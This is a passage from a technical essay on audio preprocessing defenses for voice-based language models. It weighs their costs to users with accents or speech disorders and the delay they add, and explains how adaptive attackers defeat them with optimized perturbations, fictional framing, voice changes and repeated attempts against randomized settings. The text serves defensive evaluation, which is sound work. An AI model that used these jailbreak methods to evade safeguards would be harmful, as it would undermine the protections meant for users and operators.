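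Kim and colleagues were trying to preserve emotion, whereas a defense against emotional delivery would aim to remove it, since panic and anger can weaken refusals. At 44%, much of an attacker's anger would still reach the model, while much of an honest user's distress would be lost. No single setting satisfies both the defender, who wants a score near 25%, and the user, who wants one near 70%. Sending the converted speech only to a safety check and the original to the model avoids this conflict, but leaves the model exposed to the original delivery.

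Voice conversion preserves words better than emotion. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), the systems that hid identity most thoroughly had word error rates of 3.2% to 4.8%, compared with 1.85% for the original recordings. Their emotion scores differed by more than 17 points, and the loss varied by emotion. *NPU-NTU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024) reports word error rates of about 2.6% with slightly weaker identity protection. *Emotionless* (2019) reports that a system designed to make emotional speech neutral cut the accuracy of emotion recognition by 96%, but its output had a word error rate of 35%. Later converters preserve words much better, though most were not designed to erase emotion.

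Converting everyone to one voice also removes the vocal differences between speakers. If a couple asks an assistant to settle an argument, they sound like one person contradicting themselves. If one of them asks for a reminder, the model can't tell which one.

Denoising can also remove sounds other than speech that the user wants the model to process. If someone holds a phone near a car engine and asks what the rattle means, the rattle has to reach the model. So does a song the user wants to identify, or a smoke alarm in the background. In their survey of voice conversion, Song and colleagues note that whether to keep background sound depends on the task, and that it carries a lot of information in singing. They also warn that noise in the input can blur the emotion in converted speech. A service could skip denoising when the user asks about a sound, but it would first have to interpret the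 request, and an attacker could ask about a sound to avoid the denoising.

### Speakers who lose the most

A fixed pitch target changes some voices much more than others. With a target of 150 Hz, a processor lowers a 155 Hz voice by 0.6 semitones, a 210 Hz voice by 5.8 and a child's 270 Hz voice by 10.2. Larger shifts generally leave more artifacts, so the people furthest from the target would probably have the most damaged speech. Separate targets for high and low voices would reduce the shifts, but similar voices on either side of the boundary would end up far apart in pitch.

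Speech disorders raise the same problem with speed. According to Song and colleagues, dysarthria, a disorder of speech control, can affect pronunciation, breathing, resonance, rhythm and the voice itself. If someone with the condition speaks at two syllables per second, a processor with a target of four would halve the length of sounds that were already hard to make out. None of the tests of enhancement, codecs and conversion described here includes results for people with speech disorders, so the size of this harm is unknown.

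In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026), Okocha and Grant passed conversations in African-accented English through neural codecs and transcribed the results with Whisper. The word error rate was 17.3% before compression.

| Codec | Bit rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.3% |
| DAC | 16 kbps | 28.3% |
| EnCodec | 24 kbps | 29.4% |
| EnCodec | 12 kbps | 30.3% |
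| EnCodec | 6 kbps | 32.5% |
| EnCodec | 3 kbps | 37.3% |
| SemantiCodec | 0.31 kbps | 76.2% |

EnCodec at 12 kbps or less stopped the attack that made Qwen2-Audio say "Hey Qwen", while 24 kbps let it through half the time. For these speakers, a setting that stopped the attack raises the word error rate by 13 points, and 24 kbps raises it by 12. Most of the loss comes from using the codec at all, so raising the bit rate would weaken protection and barely improve comprehension.

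The real loss may be smaller. Okocha and Grant report an error rate of 29.7% for DAC at 8 kbps in their main results, but 21.2% in a separate comparison. They also did not run the same test on speakers with other accents, so some of the loss could come from the conversational style of the recordings. The codecs' pitch errors correlated closely with recognition errors, which is a reason to check pitch when choosing a codec.

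Training can repair some of the damage. After Okocha and Grant adapted about 1% of DAC's parameters on 35 hours of African-accented speech, the error rate with DAC fell from 21.2% to 17.8%, close to the rate without compression. Such training may help a service whose users' accents are known in advance, but a codec that reproduces unusual speech more faithfully might also reproduce more of an adversarial perturbation. Okocha and Grant did not test for this.

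Other comparisons show that the disadvantage depends on the method. *On the Language and Gender Biases* (2025) reports that conventional telephone codecs produce a significant gap in audio quality between male and female speech, while with neural codecs quality varies more between languages. Rai (2024), in *DENOASR*, narrowed the gap in word error rate between men and women without harming overall accuracy by denoising only recordings whose estimated intelligibility fell below a threshold. Selective denoising would suit ordinary background noise, but it would probably skip a faint optimized perturbation, which hardly affects how intelligible the speech is to a listener.

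Voice conversion doesn't reliably remove accents either. In *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) converted speakers with 13 accents to other voices. An accent classifier was right 56% of the time on the original recordings and 50% of the time after one of the two conversion methods. A person whose accent the model handles badly would therefore get an artificial voice and a delay, and still have the accent. An attacker who relies on an accent would also keep it.

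### A delay budget for live conversation

People usually answer each other within a few hundred milliseconds, so a voice assistant has little time to spare. The delay that a processor adds has three parts:

added delay = sound it must collect + look-ahead + computation

A processor that works in frames has to wait for each frame to fill and for any later sound, called look-ahead, that it needs to finish that frame. If it runs while the user is speaking, the user notices only the delay that remains after the last word.

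Light processing adds very little delay. Smoothing over two samples at 16 kHz adds at most one sample, or 0.06 milliseconds. A resampling filter that looks 32 samples ahead adds 2 milliseconds in each direction. Spectral gating takes longer because it must wait for a whole frame, plus a few later frames if the mask is smoothed over time.

Voice conversion is much slower. Kim and colleagues' system collects 320 milliseconds of speech at a time for the network that extracts its content, then waits for another 120 milliseconds of speech to align that content with the new voice. The codec adds 60 milliseconds because it produces the finer codes, which depend on the coarser ones, a few frames later. The total delay is 500 milliseconds before computation. On an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, computation takes 0.17 seconds per second of sound, or 54 milliseconds for each 320-millisecond piece.

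The table adds up the figures for a light pipeline and a heavy one. The heavy pipeline removes noise before conversion because converters handle noisy audio badly. The conversion figures come from Kim and colleagues, and the rest are illustrative.

| Stage | Light pipeline | Heavy pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling and back | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| Gating, one frame | 32 ms | 32 ms |
| Gating, two later frames | 16 ms | 16 ms |
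| Computation for these steps | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Conversion, collecting speech | – | 320 ms |
| Conversion, look-ahead | – | 120 ms |
| Conversion, codec | – | 60 ms |
| Conversion, computation | – | 54 ms |
| Total | 57 ms | 611 ms |

Few users would notice a delay of 57 milliseconds, but 611 milliseconds would make an assistant feel slow. Kim and colleagues also tried collecting only 160 milliseconds of sound at a time, which would cut the heavy pipeline's delay to about 450 milliseconds. This doubles the computation per second of sound, so the same hardware could serve only half as many people.

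Neither total includes the time needed to estimate a speaking rate. At four syllables per second, miscounting by one syllable gives an error of 25% over one second of speech but 8% over three. People also speed up and slow down within a sentence, so a short sample may not be typical. A processor might therefore need about three seconds of speech before it could set the speed.

The wait is less serious than it sounds if the assistant answers only after the person has finished. Once the processor has its estimate, it can work through the stored speech faster than new speech arrives. At 0.17 seconds of computation per second of sound, the time t needed to clear a three-second backlog is

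t = 0.17 × (3 + t), so t ≈ 0.6 seconds

For requests longer than about 3.6 seconds, the processor catches up before the person stops speaking, so the estimate adds nothing to the final delay. If a request ends at exactly three seconds, about half a second of computation remains. Catching up would take longer on a busy server that shares its graphics cards among many users.

A three-second wait would be unworkable for assistants that respond while the user is still talking or stop when the user interrupts. A service could detect interruptions from the original sound and normalize only what the model interprets, but it would still have to use a default speed for the first few seconds of each conversation.

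Diffusion is harder to fit into the budget because it runs its network repeatedly. If it took 30 steps of 20 milliseconds each (invented but plausible figures), it would add 600 milliseconds, and a version that needs the complete recording could not start until the person had finished speaking. Activation patching adds work inside the model. Djanibekov and colleagues estimate that it triples the computation for each answer, on top of the denoising. A service could run some of those passes in parallel to limit the delay, but this would not reduce the total computation.

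## Attackers who know the processing is there

The processing causes misheard words, lost tone and delay for every user, but how much protection it provides depends on the attacker. Most of the successes described so far were against attackers who prepared their recordings as if nothing would alter them. An adaptive attacker knows about the defense and designs the attack to work despite it.

### The processor becomes part of the target

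Without a defense, the attacker looks for a recording x that makes the model M give a harmful answer. If a service puts a processor N in front of the model, the attacker looks for a different x:

without the processor: M(x) is harmful

with the processor: M(N(x)) is harmful

An attacker who knows about N treats it as the first stage of a slightly larger model and searches only among perturbations that survive it. A test with unaware attackers therefore measures how many of the old recordings N breaks, but not how many other recordings would have worked.

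A fixed processing step helps against an adaptive attacker only if it removes something the attack needs. Down-sampling to 14 kHz and back can still output almost any sound below 7 kHz, so it stops such an attacker only if the attack needs higher frequencies. Peak scaling never outputs a quiet recording, so an attack that depended on quietness would fail however well the attacker prepared. Transcription passes only words to the language model, so it blocks any attack that needs an angry voice or a faint pattern to get through.

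Limiting the range of sounds a processor can output gives attackers fewer options, but it also removes more of the user's voice. Unfortunately, this means that stronger protection comes with a greater loss of tone and comprehension.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows a long tradition in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design of the defense and has plenty of computing power. Without that assumption, a test may measure the attacker's ignorance instead of the strength of the defense. The paper tested 12 published defenses for text-based systems, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. None of the 12 processed sound, so these figures are weak evidence about any particular audio processor, but they are a good reason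 to distrust a low attack success rate measured only with attackers who didn't know about the processing.

### Adaptive attacks on spoken requests

Jin and colleagues repeated the AdvWave attack on LLaMA-Omni with an attacker who had full knowledge of the defense and optimized the appended noise with the defense running. Peri and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on one of their Flan-T5 models, with white noise 24 decibels below the speech. The table compares the attack success rates with those of unaware attackers:

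| Defense | Model | No defense | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise (Jin and colleagues) | LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 54.8% | Above 70% |
| Smoothing | LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 56.5% | Above 78.1% |
| Down-sampling | LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 54.2% | Above 70% |
| Protective pattern | LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 2.9% | 66% to 69% |
| Added noise (Peri and colleagues) | Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 2.5% | 68.2% |

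None of the three simple methods tested on LLaMA-Omni cut the adaptive attacker's success rate by more than about 8 points, and some, including smoothing, raised it above the undefended rate.

Jin and colleagues hypothesize that the processing worked like data augmentation, which alters training examples so that a model learns to cope with variation. An attacker who optimizes a sound through a smoothing filter has to find one that doesn't depend on fine detail, and such a sound may be more reliable in general. They ran the test only once, with one attack on one model, so the increase could be partly chance. Chance is less likely to explain the loss of most of the protection.

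Their own defense, the protective pattern, did best but also lost the most effectiveness. They report that it reduced the attack's success by 11.9%, leaving a success rate of 66% if they mean percentage points or 69% if they mean a relative reduction. They call this strong robustness, but about two thirds of the attacks still worked, compared with 2.9% when the attacker didn't know about the defense.

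Added noise was somewhat more effective in the older test. After 50 steps of optimization, about 60% of attacks had succeeded, compared with about 80% without the noise. After 100 steps, where Peri and colleagues stopped, the figures were 68.2% and 90.9%. The noise prevented about a quarter of the successes at both points. The success rate with noise was still rising, and they warn that an attacker who ran more steps could do better.

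The adaptive attacker also had to make the perturbation much louder. Its average level rose from 60 decibels below the speech to 10 decibels below it, or from a thousandth of the speech's amplitude to about a third. That is about five times the amplitude of the noise the defender added to drown out the perturbation.

Compression seems to have the same weakness. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* reports that attacks designed with compression in mind largely survive it, though the experiments measured whether an attack could force a particular output, not whether it stopped the model from refusing. The speech recognition tests by Prescott and colleagues suggested the same weakness.

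All of these results concern optimized perturbations. An attacker who only changes the speed or pitch has no fine pattern to adapt, but could instead look for edits that the processor corrects badly.

### Is a higher cost worth having?

A defense that an attacker can beat with more effort may still be useful. Many people who try to misuse a voice service will not compute adversarial audio, and some will give up after a few refusals. Nasr and colleagues broke filters that they still consider useful against unsophisticated attacks.

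The perturbation's loudness also matters if the attacker targets someone else's assistant. A perturbation at a thousandth of the speech's amplitude could go unnoticed in a video or song, while one at a third of the speech's amplitude would probably sound wrong. But many jailbreaks come from the account holder, who doesn't need to hide the sound.

However, attackers may need to do the work of beating the defense only once. Gupta and colleagues optimized a single sound that worked on many different requests. If someone finds a sound like that for a defended system and posts it online, others can use it without repeating the work. Meanwhile, the defense burdens users on every request. On the model that Peri and colleagues attacked adaptively, even weaker noise, 30 decibels below the speech, lowered the share of harmless questions that got a helpful answer from 42% to 30%.

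The attacker will also compare prices. Feng and colleagues timed their attacks on ten open models, including the time to prepare the audio, run the model and judge the answers:

| Attack | Time per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 3.3 seconds | 7.1% |
| Fictional framing | 11.9 seconds | 37.6% |
| Signal edits, 20 versions | 58.5 seconds | 22.3% |
| Changed voice or language, 20 versions | 74.8 seconds | 45.8% |

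Fictional framing took a fifth as long as signal edits and worked more often. Doubling the time signal edits take would hardly affect an attacker who can use fictional framing instead. Audio processing should help more on a service that already handles deceptive wording well, because altering the sound may then be the quickest attack left.

Processing that makes attacks harder is worth using if users barely notice worse answers. Down-sampling on Qwen2.5-Omni would qualify because it had almost no effect on answer quality, but heavy noise on Qwen2-Audio would not.

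An audio service that processed only suspicious recordings, to spare ordinary users the processing, would probably miss attacks, since a faint perturbation sounds clean. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) had a similar problem with text in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection, but it labeled 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They then removed the classifier and protected every request.

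### Attackers who can only send recordings

The adaptive attackers in the tests above could inspect the model's internal calculations, but someone using a commercial voice service can usually only send recordings, read or listen to the replies, and try again.

An attacker can compute a perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers to the target. When Peri and colleagues tried this between their own models, which shared much of their design and training data, the attacks succeeded between 0% and 19.5% of the time. On SpeechGPT, which other researchers built, they succeeded 6.3% or 10.4% of the time, less often than random noise did. Transfer should be even harder if the attacker doesn't know how the target processes its audio.

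There is some evidence for this outside audio. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a system that reads only selected bytes of each file. When the defender changed which bytes the system read, attacks prepared on a public copy of the system transferred much less often. Larger changes to the file still brought the attacks' success rate close to 100%.

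Keeping a defense secret may not help much against an attacker who can test it. One of the text defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, MELON, runs the model twice with different instructions and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time by trial and error, without any knowledge of MELON, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Comparing a model's answers to the original and normalized recordings may have the same weakness, because an attacker can search for a recording that works on both.

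No published study appears to have tested this kind of patient attacker against a system that corrects speed, pitch and noise, so the rest of this discussion is argument supported by results from other settings.

Suppose the correction works perfectly. The attacker can no longer gain anything from the speed, pitch or background noise of a recording, but can still change its

- wording, including fictional framing and harmless material around the request
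- language and accent
- emotion, emphasis and pauses
- apparent age and gender, as far as these show in more than pitch
- place in a conversation, after several harmless exchanges.

A speed corrector would standardize only one of the features that Feng and colleagues varied in their changed-voice attack, speaking rate, and their averages don't show how much of the attack's success depended on it.

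Real processors also make errors, and a patient attacker can benefit from ones that look harmless. Suppose someone sends 600 versions of a request at different speeds and pitches. A perfect processor would turn them all into the same recording, but one whose pitch estimates are off by up to half a semitone would produce hundreds of slightly different recordings, all close to plain speech. Each gives a borderline request another chance to get through, even if no single one weakens refusal much. The attacker can also search for recordings on which the estimates fail badly, without understanding why they fail.

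Transcription has an advantage here because it can turn different spoken versions of a sentence into the same text. A service could then store its decision on that text and reuse it. An attacker could get around this by rewording the request, but not by changing the sound, unless that also changed the transcript.

### Randomized processing

Defenders can make the processing unpredictable so that attackers can't prepare for one fixed step. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) argued for this in image recognition. An attacker who doesn't know which transformation will be applied has to find a change that works for all of them. But attackers can also prepare for a range of settings, and *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reported that adaptive attacks defeated all three of the randomized image defenses it tested.

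Randomizing the settings also helps a persistent attacker, because a recording that failed once may succeed when the settings change. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

If an attacker has 100 recordings and random settings stop each one nine times in ten, sending every recording 20 times will succeed at least once for about 88 of them, because the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If the service instead uses one fixed setting that stops 90 of the recordings, resending those 90 doesn't help, and only the other 10 get through.

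Lucas and colleagues found this effect in image classifiers even when the defense took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies. They also made non-random versions of three randomized defenses and attacked them with full access. Two were about as strong as the originals. The third, a form of diffusion purification, classified 67% of attacked images correctly with one fixed noise pattern, compared with 88% with fresh noise each time. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the original. Most of this defense's protection therefore came from the denoising, and varying the noise among a few patterns supplied the rest.

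For a voice service, this suggests choosing the settings at random once per account and then keeping them. An attack prepared on one account might fail on another, and resending a recording would not change the settings. An attacker could still open several accounts or tune an attack to one of them. Fixed settings also lose part of their advantage if the model chooses its words at random, because resending the same recording can then produce a different response.

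One argument for fresh randomness is that it makes it harder for attackers who see only replies to tell whether each change to a recording helped. But they may not need that feedback. Bayoumi and colleagues let a language model make up to ten attempts at each of 100 harmful text requests to a Qwen model protected by their strongest defense. The attacking model succeeded on 48 requests when it could read the replies and on 41 when it was told only that each attempt had failed. A fixed set of prompts, tried once each, had succeeded on 11, so most of the gain came from having more attempts.

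### Limits on attempts

That result supports limiting the number of attempts directly. In the same study, the success rate on the attacker's first attempt was always within 7 points of the rate for the fixed prompts, and the large increases came on later attempts. A limit would also work against changes in wording, accent or language, which normalization does not remove.

Normalization could make it easier to limit repeated attempts at a refused request. A service may not recognize 20 recordings at different pitches as the same request, but if normalization makes the recordings or their transcripts nearly identical, they are easy to match. The service could then count those attempts toward the limit without counting unrelated refusals.

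A limit that counts all refusals would be unfair to some users. The undefended models tested by Feng and colleagues refused 17.1% of harmless requests, many on sensitive subjects. A nurse who asked 30 similar questions in a day would get about five refusals, so a limit of five would lock out someone who had done nothing wrong. Attackers can also avoid the limit by spreading attempts over many accounts or by running an open model on their own computers.

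### What a convincing evaluation would need

An evaluation should attack the whole system, with the processor running and its design known to the attacker. It should report results separately for attackers with full access and for those who can only send recordings, because a processor could fail against one and be useful against the other. For speed and pitch correction, the attacker should be able to search for edits that the software measures badly, not just use the ones its designers expected.

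Tests should also let the attacker change methods. If normalization stops signal edits but the same person succeeds a minute later with an accent or a story, the system is not much safer. Feng and colleagues call for testing audio defenses against adaptive attacks, which their own experiments did not include. Tests should use human attackers as well as automated ones. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time.

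Results should show how attack success grows with the number of attempts or optimization steps. Peri and colleagues plotted success against optimization steps. For repeated recordings, the plot should extend well beyond 20 attempts and include a curve for the same number of plain attempts. This would distinguish a defense that only delays a successful attack from one that prevents it.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense is strong unless evaluators have ruled out a faulty attack. They should first check that the attack succeeds without the defense, and then that it does better when they allow more steps or a louder perturbation. Randomness in the defense makes the results harder to judge, so Lucas and colleagues recommend fixed defenses where possible. A randomized processor should at least have a fixed version that evaluators can test first.

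The choice of test model matters too. In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues on a Llama model, two text defenses had similar attack success rates against fixed prompts, 8.0% and 7.0%. With ten attempts, the rates rose to 16.3% and 31.3%, so the defense that had seemed slightly better failed about twice as often as the other. On a Qwen model, the two stayed close together. Testing an audio defense on a single model with a fixed set of recordings could mislead a designer in the same way.

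The comparison needs large samples, because with 100 requests per condition, a difference between 60% and 70% could easily be chance, while with 1,000 it almost certainly would not be. People should check at least a sample of the answers, since automated judges make mistakes that an attack can exploit. Nasr and colleagues verified all their successful attacks by hand.

Finally, the same settings have to be tested on harmless requests in a wide range of voices, with refusals and word errors reported beside the attack success rate. This doesn't require a large laboratory. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per harmful request and 165 hours in total for eight full adaptive runs, running the models under attack on a single consumer graphics card. Audio tests would take longer, but a developer who plans to process every user's voice could still do them.
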